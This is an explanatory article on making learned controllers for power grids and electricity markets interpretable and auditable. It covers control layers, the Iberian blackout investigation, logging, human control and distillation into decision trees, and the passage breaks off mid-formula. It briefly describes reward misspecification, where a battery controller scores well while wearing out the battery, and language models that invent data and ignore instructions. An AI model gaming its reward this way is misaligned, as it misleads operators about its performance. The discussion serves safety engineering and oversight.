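# Interpretable and auditable control of power grids and electricity markets

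## How grids and electricity markets are run, and where learned software has entered

Interpretable and auditable control is the practice of running power grids and electricity markets with software whose decisions people can follow or check. Computers have controlled parts of the grid for decades, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote. Some newer programs are instead fitted to data, and even their makers may be unable to tell why they produce a given output. The subject draws on power engineering, machine learning, security and market regulation.

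### Balance, limits and the loss of one element

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so plants, batteries and imports have to supply power at the moment customers draw it. Operators see whether supply and demand match by watching the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is nominally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares each interconnected grid to a single large machine whose generators all turn together. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows down when supply falls short, and the frequency rises or falls with its speed.

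Small frequency deviations happen all the time and do no harm, but a large one is dangerous because generators disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection worsens the power shortage.

Power also has to reach customers without overheating the equipment that carries it. Every line has a thermal limit, and its line loading is the flow divided by that limit. A line with a loading above 1 is overloaded. Electricity spreads over all available paths according to physics, regardless of the contracts between buyers and sellers, so an operator cannot simply send power around a full line. The operator can instead change which plants produce (redispatch) or how lines connect at substations (switching, or topology control).

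Equipment fails without warning, so operators must do more than keep every line below its limit. The N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single element. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the European Commission's rulebook for operating transmission grids in the Union, states that after a contingency, the elements still in operation must be able to handle the new situation without breaking any security limit.

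Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 1,000 megawatts (MW), carry 600 MW apiece, a loading of 0.6. If one line trips, the other has to carry 1,200 MW, a loading of 1.2. Unless the operator has a remedy ready, such as a plant that can change its output in time, it has to reduce the total transfer to 1,000 MW before either line fails. Until then, the grid is in what the regulation calls the alert state, in which every limit is respected but a listed contingency would violate one and the available remedies would not suffice. The emergency state begins once a limit is actually violated. System operators determine which state the grid is in by simulating the failures on their contingency list, which the European Commission requires them to do at least every 15 minutes.

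### The layers of control, from milliseconds to a day ahead

The fastest layer consists of protection relays. A relay measures current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, usually within tens of milliseconds, which is too quickly for a person to approve the action first. The rule is typically a threshold and a delay, which an engineer chose and can look up.

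Over the next seconds, frequency control takes over. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) distinguishes primary control, an immediate response by devices that measure conditions on the spot, from secondary control, which a central system directs. The main primary device is the generator's governor. Its rule is a straight line called droop:

ΔP / P_rated = −(1/R) × (Δf / f_nominal)

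Here ΔP is the change in output, Δf the frequency deviation and R the droop setting, often 5 per cent. If the frequency falls from 60 to 59.94 hertz, a drop of 0.1 per cent, a 600 MW unit with 5 per cent droop raises its output by 2 per cent, or 12 MW. (Real governors also have a deadband, a narrow range around the nominal frequency in which they do not respond.)

Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to its nominal value. That is the work of secondary control, chiefly automatic generation control, a central program that sends new set-points to plants. Its input is the area control error, for which the European regulation gives the formula

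ACE = ΔP + K × Δf

where ΔP is now the area's actual net exchange with its neighbours minus the scheduled exchange, and K converts hertz into megawatts. Take an area that should export 500 MW but exports 450, while the frequency stands at 49.98 hertz and K is 2,000 MW per hertz. The error is −50 − 40 = −90 MW, so the area needs to produce about 90 MW more. NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* expects the operator's system to collect the data for this calculation at least every six seconds. The full correction takes longer: NERC's own definition, reproduced in ps-wiki's *Secondary Control*, places secondary control in the "minutes" time frame and includes the dispatcher's manual adjustments in it.

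The control room works on the same scale of minutes. Its staff monitor the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers measurements and transmits commands, and an energy management system, which runs forecasts and network calculations. They redispatch plants, switch lines, call on reserves and, in the worst case, disconnect customers. Computers run extensive simulations to support these decisions, but a certified operator normally gives the order. Under European law, regional coordinators issue recommendations to system operators, but each system operator decides whether to follow them and remains responsible for the security of its own area.

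Markets operate on timescales from minutes to a day. CAISO's *Resource performance expectations refresher training* (2026), a course from the system operator for most of California, lists day-ahead, hour-ahead, fifteen-minute and five-minute processes. In each run, market clearing selects the bids that meet demand at the lowest cost possible within the network's limits, and the same optimisation sets the prices. This layer has also long been automatic. The calculation is far too large to do by hand, but people wrote its objective and constraints and can inspect them.

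Grids have relied for decades on machines that act before a person could intervene, so it is late to object to automation itself. The older automatic controls all follow written rules. After a disturbance, an investigator who knows the droop setting and the recorded frequency can work out what a governor should have done and compare it with what the governor did. Investigators can't make this comparison for a learned controller unless its builders provide another way to check its actions.

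### How a program learns a rule

Most learned software on the grid comes from supervised learning. Developers collect past cases with known answers, such as a day's weather paired with that day's demand, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs are close to those answers. This suits forecasting, because the actual value always becomes known a little later.

Control problems seldom come with a list of right answers. Nobody knows the best switching action for each of the millions of conditions a grid can be in. Reinforcement learning gets round this by trial and error. At each step t the policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) receives an observation and outputs an action, and a simulator returns the next condition of the grid together with a number, the reward r_t. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total

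r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a congested grid, the observation might be the loading of every line, the actions might be substation switches and changes in plant output, and the reward might subtract points for each overload and each euro spent. After a very large number of simulated days the policy sits in the weights of a neural network.

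The designers specify what they want only through the reward and the limits they build around it, so an omission in either can produce a flawed policy without anyone noticing. The policy is also trained only on a simulated grid, so the training does not guarantee how it will perform if the real grid behaves differently in some rare condition.

### What runs today, what is on trial and what exists only in simulation

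Forecasting is the most established use of learned software. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting from 2026, reports that utilities already use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to forecast load and weather, manage vegetation near lines and coordinate small energy sources. Britain's system operator applies deep learning to satellite images to estimate solar output for the next few hours, according to Switchgear Magazine. T&D World's *How AI Is Reinventing the Grid, One Algorithm at a Time* reports that PG&E, a California utility, watches for wildfires partly by using algorithms to scan images from more than 650 cameras. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* also lists line monitoring and fault isolation as uses.

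All of these programs can affect the grid without controlling it. Operators use demand forecasts to decide which plants to start, so an error in a forecast causes a shortage or a surplus. It is unclear how widely such programs are used. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI system in their operations within 60 days, which suggests that the commission had no complete list.

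Learned software is also used to process planning paperwork. PJM, the system operator for a large part of the eastern United States, uses HyperQ, a tool developed with Google's Tapestry, to review applications to connect new plants to the grid. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, says the tool checks, for example, whether an applicant has proved control of its site, and flags what is missing for the staff. Khan also rules out autonomous operation of the grid.

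Fast approximations of grid calculations are at an earlier stage. Conventional software finds the flows on a network by solving a large set of equations, and a planner or operator may need thousands of solutions to test thousands of failures. A neural network trained on solved cases can produce an approximate answer almost at once. A grid foundation model is a large model trained on broad grid data and then adapted to several tasks, such as estimating flows or forecasting. The speed is attractive for N-1 screening, but a wrong approximation could hide a serious failure, so conventional software would still have to confirm the result.

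Most of the activity here is research and demonstration. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds tools for operations, connection studies and real-time operator support (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes joint work by the Texas system operator ERCOT and MIT on machine learning for connection planning. Southern California Edison expected to demonstrate AI power-flow simulation within a year, according to T&D World. CAISO is exploring foundation models that forecast spare capacity across the western grid, and it compares them with classical methods before drawing any conclusion.

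Public evidence suggests that reinforcement learning for control-room decisions is still largely confined to simulation. A leading open example is LF Energy's *AINETUS*, which came out of a European research project and whose contributors include the French and Dutch–German grid operators RTE and TenneT. Its agents recommend switching and redispatch to relieve congested lines, with an explanation and an uncertainty estimate, and the operator decides. The project is at the sandbox stage, and its developers train and validate the agents in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator. Related work in Germany is also at the research stage. DLR's *Artificial intelligence for the safe and secure control of critical power grids* describes a one-year project in 2025 on machine learning in grid control, including ways to detect tampering early.

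RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and found that overall performance began to decline as more operators had AI tools. Operators with the tools chose from a much wider range of actions, and operators without them struggled to interpret and respond to the unexpected ones. The result comes from a model described in a working paper, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be on a real grid. It does suggest that testing one operator's tool by itself may miss a problem, and that it matters whether the tool's actions are legible to neighbouring operators as well as to its owner.

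### Language models in and near the control room

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have entered grid operations faster than reinforcement learning, mainly because their developers gave them clerical and advisory jobs. The clearest case is at CAISO, where owners of plants and lines must request permission to take equipment out of service, and someone must check each request for errors and conflicts. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described a 2025 pilot of Genie, a tool that looks for anomalies in the requests and answers questions with references to procedures and past cases. Its suggestions were to stay advisory.

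Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool was in production by mid-2026. As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, CAISO receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. Each night, before the reviewers start work, the software goes through the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes. The reviewers see the evidence behind each flag and make the final decision.

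Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which sells the tool. His figures measure speed, and he gives no rate of missed or false alarms. When a listener at the panel he reports on asked how to test for missed events, the answer was general advice to compare with classical methods, validate each use separately and keep people involved. The deployment shows that a language model can sort requests under supervision in a working grid organisation, but it does not extend to dispatch.

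eGridGPT comes closer to operating decisions and remains a research project. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory designed it as an assistant for control-room operators, and Global Transmission sets out how it works. An operator asks a question. The system combines it with live measurements, estimates of the grid's condition and contingency analyses, and the language model drafts possible actions. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, then tests those actions before the operator sees them. The operator makes the decision. The laboratory also benchmarks the model against NERC's examinations for system operators.

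The simulation step guards against language models' tendency to invent plausible falsehoods. In Khuhro's account, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) told the panel that the models make up data classes that do not exist and sometimes ignore instructions. PNNL's design has the model call conventional power-flow solvers and rerun the contingency analysis on whatever it recommends. This check can catch an action that would overload a line, but it cannot show why the model proposed one safe action over another.

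Several groups are trying to move AI tools from demonstrations to industrial conditions. PNNL and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI aids in a laboratory control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents an architecture that connects language-model agents to a transmission operator's own study tools, with human checkpoints. It also notes that most demonstrations so far use simplified cases, whereas real studies involve large networks, confidential data and strict procedures. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy summary, similarly reports that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control.

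### The exception in the market

A five-minute market has 288 intervals a day, and a battery can profit by charging in one and discharging in another. Its owner has to offer a bid stack, a set of quantities and prices, for each interval, and a human trader could hardly revise all of them well. Many owners therefore use an autobidder, a program that forecasts prices, computes the bids and submits them. A person sets its limits beforehand and reviews the results afterwards. A few suppliers provide the autobidders for many of these batteries.

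Some autobidders run a written optimisation using a learned price forecast, and in others the bidding policy itself may be learned. Either way, if the bid clears, the battery charges or discharges. The control room's rule that a person decides does not cover these bids, so a learned model can change physical flows on the grid through the market without anyone approving the particular bid.

### Interpretable, explained afterwards, auditable

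Suppose a 50 MW battery starts discharging at full power at 18:05, and a regulator wants to know why. Its owner might be able to offer three different things.

The controller might be interpretable, meaning that its builders designed it so that a person can see from the model itself why it acts as it does. Here it could consist of two rules. It discharges at full power if the price is at least $120 per megawatt-hour and the battery is at least 30 per cent full, and it charges if the price is below $40. At 18:05 the price was $180 and the battery was 72 per cent full, so the regulator can see why it discharged. The regulator can also see that it would have stayed idle at $110.

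If the controller is a neural network, the owner may instead use a second method to construct an explanation after the decision, called a post-hoc explanation. One common type divides the output among the inputs. Starting from the battery's average output of −2 MW, it might credit 34 MW to the price, 11 MW to the hour and 7 MW to the state of charge, which adds up to the observed 50 MW. These figures are useful, but they describe the network's behavior without tracing how it computed the output. Another method might divide the 50 MW differently, and the figures don't establish what would have happened at $110. In an interview published by Help Net Security, *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026), the data scientist Christian Debes makes much the same distinction between models whose decision path can be traced and systems whose builders can only approximate the reason for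 an output.

The third possibility is a record like this one:

```
18:05:00   inputs     price 180 $/MWh (received 18:04:31), charge 72%
           model      version 4.2, checksum 9f3c...
           output     discharge 50 MW
           filter     no correction
           approval   none required
```

A controller is auditable if an outsider can use its records to reconstruct and check each decision later, whether or not anyone can read the model. The auditor loads version 4.2, confirms the checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), feeds in the stored inputs and should get 50 MW. If the model uses random numbers, the record must include them too. A result of 20 MW would mean the record, the model or the replay is wrong. The auditor can also answer one of the regulator's questions by entering a price of $110 and seeing the output, although this doesn't make the network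 any more readable.

A controller can be interpretable or auditable without being both. The two-line rule is readable, but without a log nobody can prove that it was the rule running at 18:05 or that it received a price of $180. If the network has a good log, people can check each of its decisions, but they may still not know what it will do in untested conditions.

Suppliers and developers often blur "interpretable" and "auditable". OATI describes its software as auditable because users can trace and explain every answer, and AINETUS uses explainability techniques to make its recommendations "transparent and auditable". Citations and explanations help an operator judge a recommendation on the spot, but an investigator months later needs a record of the inputs, the model version and the action taken. These records often seem to be missing. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage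 rising power demand*, quotes an expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

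## Why require controllers that can be audited

Software can work well even if the utility using it cannot reconstruct what it did. People give four main reasons for requiring more than good performance. Some of these reasons support a readable controller, some a full record of what the controller did, and some a limit that an outside check enforces.

*Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems*, lecture slides by Donti from MIT, similarly separates needs from techniques. Engineers need to know whether they can deploy a model with confidence, what it prioritises or misses, and how to diagnose a failure. The techniques build recognisable parts into the model, verify its behaviour, enforce limits on it or improve its data. Donti presents matching techniques to needs as work still to be done.

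### Rare states and average scores

Blackouts begin in unusual conditions, and training and test data contain few, if any, examples of those conditions. A controller's average score therefore depends almost entirely on how it handles ordinary conditions. If this is right, a good average score does not show that the controller is safe.

Suppose engineers test a controller on 10,000 simulated days, five of which contain the start of a cascade. If it fails on those five and handles all the rest, it still scores 99.95 per cent.

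The engineers can test the dangerous cases separately, but they need many. If a controller fails in a fraction p of such cases, the chance that it passes n independent ones is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 3,000 dangerous cases without a failure. No real grid supplies that many, so the engineers have to simulate them, and a simulator contains only the kinds of danger that its builders thought of or took from history.

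A test set drawn from earlier blackouts in continental Europe would have had no case like the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, reports that rising voltage and the disconnection of one plant after another had never before led to a blackout in continental Europe. But *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US research institute EPRI, notes that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that plants and customers had often disconnected as a result. Engineers could have simulated a more severe case before one happened.

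Average scores can also hide faults that come from the learning itself. *Learning to control in power systems* applies a classification from AI safety research to grid control and works through four concrete safety problems, with case studies in frequency regulation and distribution grid control. With an incomplete reward, for example, a battery controller rewarded only for keeping the frequency steady might score very well while wearing out the battery. The paper recommends treating such risks as central to the design from the start.

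One objection to requiring auditable controllers is that written rules also fail in rare states. Spain and Portugal both had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that these schemes worked as designed on 28 April but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation and the problem was excess voltage. EPRI adds that disconnecting customers tends to raise an already high voltage further.

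A readable rule offers no protection against a danger that nobody considered, but an engineer who does consider it can work out from the rule what will happen, even in a state that has never occurred. Anyone who read these schemes with overvoltage in mind could see that they responded to frequency but not to voltage. With a neural network, the engineer would have to try many states and might still miss the dangerous ones.

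Rare states are therefore a modest reason to require readable controllers and a stronger reason to require an enforced limit. Donti contrasts robust control with reinforcement learning using neural networks. Robust control, an older branch of engineering, comes with a proof of stability but uses simple policies. Reinforcement learning performs better on average but can fail catastrophically. Donti's method lets a network propose any action, then moves the proposal to the nearest action that the proof covers. This works without anyone having to read the network. The proof assumes a range of possible disturbances, which engineers still have to choose well.

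### Finding the cause: the Iberian blackout

After a failure, investigators need to find the cause so that it can be corrected and the failure is less likely to recur. They can explain why a controller contributed only if they know what inputs it received and what it did. Every controller that can affect the grid should therefore keep records that an outsider can use.

The Iberian blackout is a good test of this argument. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. European law requires a technical investigation of such events, and ENTSO-E set up an expert panel, which eventually had 49 members from system operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. It had more than 300 gigabytes of data for the factual report alone, according to heise online's *Blackout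 in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

The events depended on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields and delivers no energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage.

The panel could reconstruct the main sequence to the second. Between 12:03 and 12:22 the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators in Spain and France damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. Wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced. When large plants cut their output by about 500 MW, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further.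 A transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57, disconnecting 355 MW. At 12:33:16 the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and within two more seconds it lost another 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss further reduced the absorption of reactive power. The peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and the last link to France stopped at 12:33:24.

The investigators could also simulate what would have happened under different conditions. The simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also indicate that the peninsula would still have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe with more inertia (more heavy rotating machines on the grid), which might have seemed a natural remedy.

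Small wind and solar units lost 208 MW in the first minute for reasons that remain unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that missing fault recordings prevented it from identifying why some generators tripped before the blackout. The owners of these generators all told the panel that they had no such data. The panel also warned that its table of events may omit some trips.

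ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) shows that the measured losses in the last group of disconnections were about 930 MW, but the fall in frequency implied losses of more than 1,100 MW. At least 170 MW of the losses therefore had no matching record.

Many events also happened within a very short time, and some recorders' clocks were not synchronised accurately enough to put them in order. Suppose plant A's recorder shows a trip at 17.2 seconds past the minute and plant B's shows one at 17.4. If B's clock is accurate but A's is 0.3 seconds behind, A actually tripped at 17.5, after B, and an investigator who trusts the recorders may mistake an effect for a cause.

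Other gaps came from unmonitored equipment. The transmission operator could not fully observe parts of the system and had to estimate what those parts lost. It could see little of the rooftop solar, and the panel relied on inverter manufacturers for evidence that those systems had tripped. According to the trade site Digital Substation, there were also too few phasor measurement units, which take many precisely timed readings a second, to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

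The investigation took longer because some of the data belonged to third parties. The transmission operators of Portugal and France delivered their data promptly, but the panel said that collecting data from third parties in Spain "proved more challenging" (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*, 2026). The delays disrupted the panel's original, more ambitious timetable. The panel's final report recommends a permanent framework for sharing data, so that a future investigation doesn't have to begin with legal negotiations.

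EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning, and says that the published reports do not document which decision-support tools the Spanish operators had or how those tools performed. Its criticism of the system operator's documentation deserves some caution, because Iberdrola and Endesa, which run power plants in Spain, paid for the review. The review also relied on the October report, since the final one had not yet appeared. Still, an investigator would need this information about the tools to judge whether one had misled the operators.

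None of the causes the panel identified was a learned controller. The equipment mostly followed fixed settings, but the investigation was still hard. If a learned policy had chosen the plants' reactive power, the panel would have needed the policy's inputs and the exact version of the model as well. The panel could not have deduced the plants' response from a known ratio, so a missing log would have left a larger gap in the evidence.

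The panel found the main causes and made its recommendations without complete records, partly because it could infer much of what the logs lacked from physics and written settings. It still could not explain some of the early losses.

The argument supports keeping a full record. EPRI recommends binding rules on what triggers a recording, its resolution and length, and how long owners keep it. The argument isn't enough by itself to justify requiring a readable model, although a readable model is easier to correct. The panel could recommend replacing the fixed power factor with a mode that responds to voltage, and engineers can see what that changes. Correcting a neural network usually means retraining it, which may alter its behaviour in other situations, so engineers have to repeat the tests.

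### Who is responsible

The argument from responsibility starts from the claim that someone should be answerable when a controller harms people. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if they had the right kind of control, which requires understanding what the system could do. Operators should therefore use a controller only if some identifiable person understands it well enough to be held responsible for it.

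Much depends on what "well enough" means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for such control. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant the account to apply to other systems that can endanger life, such as self-driving cars.

Under the tracking condition, a system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them, no matter how many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. The philosophers illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. A grid policy could make the same kind of mistake. If a line was usually overloaded at 18:00 on weekdays during training, the policy might learn to relieve it at that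 time instead of responding to the overload itself. It would score well while overloads kept to that schedule, but would miss one at noon.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects, given their role.

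The second half of the condition matters because one person can have the knowledge while another has the responsibility. Suppose an autobidder's supplier knows that its price forecast fails during emergencies but considers the owner responsible for the bids. The owner accepts that responsibility but believes that the forecast always works. Neither meets the condition, which requires the same person to have both.

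Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control a system without acting at the moment it operates, in reply to the objection that no one can review an action that takes milliseconds. Their example is pilots, who by default defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots exercise control earlier, by checking the system or relying on others who have checked it, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Grid engineers exercise control in much the same way when they choose and test a relay's threshold.

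Putting an operator in the loop doesn't ensure control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual difficulties: the operator has little time and limited information, and tends to accept what the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that supervision may be ineffective when a system acts at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. A rule that a person in the control room must give every order may meet legal requirements and still fail the tracing condition.

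Neither condition strictly requires a readable model. Tracing requires a person to understand the system's capabilities and effects, which they can learn from thorough tests and training. Tracking requires proof that the system responds to the right things, and reading the model is only one way to get it. The philosophers also suggest changing the surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. On a grid, the equivalent is to limit when and where a learned controller may act.

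The account has two weaknesses as a basis for rules. First, people can dispute its terms, because someone must decide which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough. Second, a system under meaningful control can still serve a bad purpose. For example, a trader who knowingly uses an autobidder to manipulate prices would meet both conditions for meaningful control.

### Noticing behaviour that nobody intended

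People can recognise unauthorised behaviour only by comparing what a controller does with what it should do. Tampering and malfunction therefore seem easier to notice when a controller follows written rules, because people can read the intended behaviour in the rules but not in a file of network weights.

If a battery has a rule to discharge only at $120 or more but discharges at $60, its owner knows at once that something is wrong. If a neural network runs the same battery, a discharge at $60 might result from an attack, a faulty price feed or a clever response to a forecast.

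Written requirements help only if someone checks equipment against them. Spain already had rules for how generators should behave at high voltage, but many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, according to ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Owners had set some thresholds too low, and some devices tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a voltage spike pass. The panel could identify these faults after the blackout because the requirements existed. Operators could have found them earlier, and the panel now recommends that they verify the settings and investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation.

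Engineers can also write down what a controller is meant to do without making the controller itself readable. For example, they can state that a battery must never discharge below 10 per cent charge and check the controller's every action against that limit. A checksum can reveal a change to the model's file, but not a fault that was already in the approved copy. The argument therefore supports written limits and a trustworthy reference copy. A readable model helps most when the unwanted behaviour stays within the limits, such as when a battery trades badly at permitted power levels.

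### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, and that a black box with an explanation attached is a poor substitute. This requirement is stricter than any in the arguments above.

The first premise concerns explanations of a black box, which usually come from fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. If the second model always agreed with the black box, people could use it instead. So it must disagree somewhere, and a user who receives an explanation can't tell whether the two models disagree in that case. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. On a grid, those cases might well include rare states such as emergencies,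 because the explanation model is fitted mostly to ordinary days.

Even if an explanatory model matched the network's outputs perfectly, that would not prove the explanation correct, because the two models may use different inputs. Prices usually peak at a particular hour, so an explanation might attribute a battery's discharge to the hour even though the network used the price.

The second premise is that readable models usually perform as well as opaque ones. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. Some of the evidence comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from trouble tickets, manhole inspections and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from reading the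 models' results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about the data. The most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used only a few variables.

Rudin also points out that people often know something that is not in the data. For example, a dispatcher may know that a crew is working near a line. With a readable policy, the dispatcher can see that no input represents the crew and adjust the recommendation. A black box does not show whether the recommendation needs adjusting or by how much.

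The New York result is limited as evidence about control. Rudin's team predicted failures and had time to study the results, clean the data and try again. A controller's actions change the situation it faces next, and it may have to choose among millions of switching combinations within minutes. Rudin accepts that some fields might need a black box but had not yet found one that does. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes slightly further and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. Neither work measures what happens when engineers make a grid controller readable, and the second premise depends on such measurements. If the second premise fails for some task, the first still gives reason to distrust explanations, but Rudin's work no longer shows that a readable alternative is available.

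### The case for accepting a controller that nobody can read

Tested reliability may matter more than understanding how a system works. Alex John London, writing about medicine in 2019, and Maya Krishnan, in a 2020 critique of interpretability, both defended versions of this view. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, although nobody fully knows how. If a controller prevents more overloads than other controllers in fair tests, it seems perverse to reject it because its weights are hard to read.

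This argument is persuasive where feedback is fast and mistakes are small. A demand forecast can be checked within hours, and a battery trades all day, so people soon notice a poor model. The argument is much less persuasive for blackouts. A drug trial can recruit patients like those who will take the drug, but cascading failures are too rare to test a controller on a few thousand of them. People therefore need another reason for confidence, such as a readable rule or a limit that has been proved to hold.

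Another objection is that conventional grid software is already too large for one person to follow. Market clearing and contingency analysis depend on large programs and network models with thousands of elements, and operators trust the results without reading the code. Requiring one person to understand every line would rule out the software that runs the grid today.

The comparison does show that the demand is unjustified, but conventional software has two advantages that don't depend on its size. Engineers can divide it into parts with separate specifications and test each part. They can also check many of its answers without understanding how it found them. To check a power-flow solution, they put the calculated voltages back into the equations and see whether supply, demand and flows balance at every point. The same check works on a neural network's solution, but not on a judgement such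 as which of two safe switching actions will leave the grid better prepared for the evening, because no equation gives the right answer in advance.

The Iberian blackout supports the argument from speed. Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped to hold the voltage down, but Spanish operators switched them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in service at 12:32, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest. Requiring a person to approve each action was a source of danger here. The panel recommends automatic control.

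But an automatic controller doesn't have to be learned. It can follow a rule that anyone can read, such as connecting a reactor whenever the voltage stays above a threshold for a set time. EPRI describes automatic switching of such equipment as effective but not widely deployed in Spain. The case shows a drawback of requiring a person's approval in real time, but it is no reason to abandon readable rules or records.

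Refusing a better controller also means losing the savings it would bring. Donti reports a simulation in which a building's existing controller used 43,709 kilowatt-hours for heating and a learned one used 33,271, about 24 per cent less, with almost the same predicted comfort. A comparable improvement on a grid would save money and fuel, and might prevent some outages. However, the learned controller achieved its saving under an enforced limit that kept its actions within what the equipment allowed, and this did not require anyone to interpret its neural network.

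Suppose a new controller would save €10 million a year and a blackout would cost €2 billion. The saving is worthwhile only if the controller adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of a blackout. By the 3/p formula above, it would take about 600 years without a blackout to show from experience alone that the controller causes one in fewer than 0.5 per cent of years. But the old controller has no such proof either, so keeping it could be the riskier choice. Decision-makers who can't wait that long can look for evidence in the design, through rules they can read or limits they can prove, or introduce the controller gradually where its mistakes would do little harm.

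These objections apply mainly to readability and human approval, and much less to records. A log doesn't restrict what kind of model a utility may use and needn't slow the model down. But storing and protecting the log costs money, and it can reveal commercial secrets or security weaknesses. Companies may also fear that it will expose them to penalties. EPRI recommends that regulators require disturbance records and give investigators the power to demand them, with strict rules on who may see the sensitive parts.

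## Turning a neural controller into rules that can be read

A utility can produce a readable controller by distillation instead of writing one by hand. Distillation trains a simple model, the student, to imitate a complex one, the teacher. The student is often a decision tree, but it can also be another readable model, such as an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input. If the tree performs well enough, the utility puts it into service instead of the neural network.

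Using the tree itself as the controller avoids Rudin's main objection to explanations, that they can misdescribe the black box. Even where the tree disagrees with the neural controller it was trained to imitate, it is still an exact description of the controller in use.

### From recorded decisions to a tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests that ends in actions. An invented one for a small grid might be:

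```
line 7 loading below 0.90?
    yes: do nothing
    no:  demand at B below 80 MW?
             yes: move line 7 to busbar 2
             no:  move demand B to busbar 2
```

Each test and each action is a node, and the action nodes are called leaves. This tree has two tests and three leaves, so it has five nodes. Its depth is two because a decision takes at most two tests.

Engineers get from a neural network to such a tree in four steps:

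1. They train the teacher by reinforcement learning until it controls the simulated grid acceptably.
2. They run the teacher in the simulator and record the state of the grid and the teacher's action at each step.
3. They fit a tree that predicts the action from the state.
4. They run the tree in the simulator by itself, on days that they kept out of the training, and measure how the grid fares.

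The third step is supervised learning with the teacher's actions as the right answers. The fitting algorithm tries many possible tests and keeps the one that best separates the actions. A common measure of how mixed a node is, the Gini impurity, is

1 − Σ p_k²

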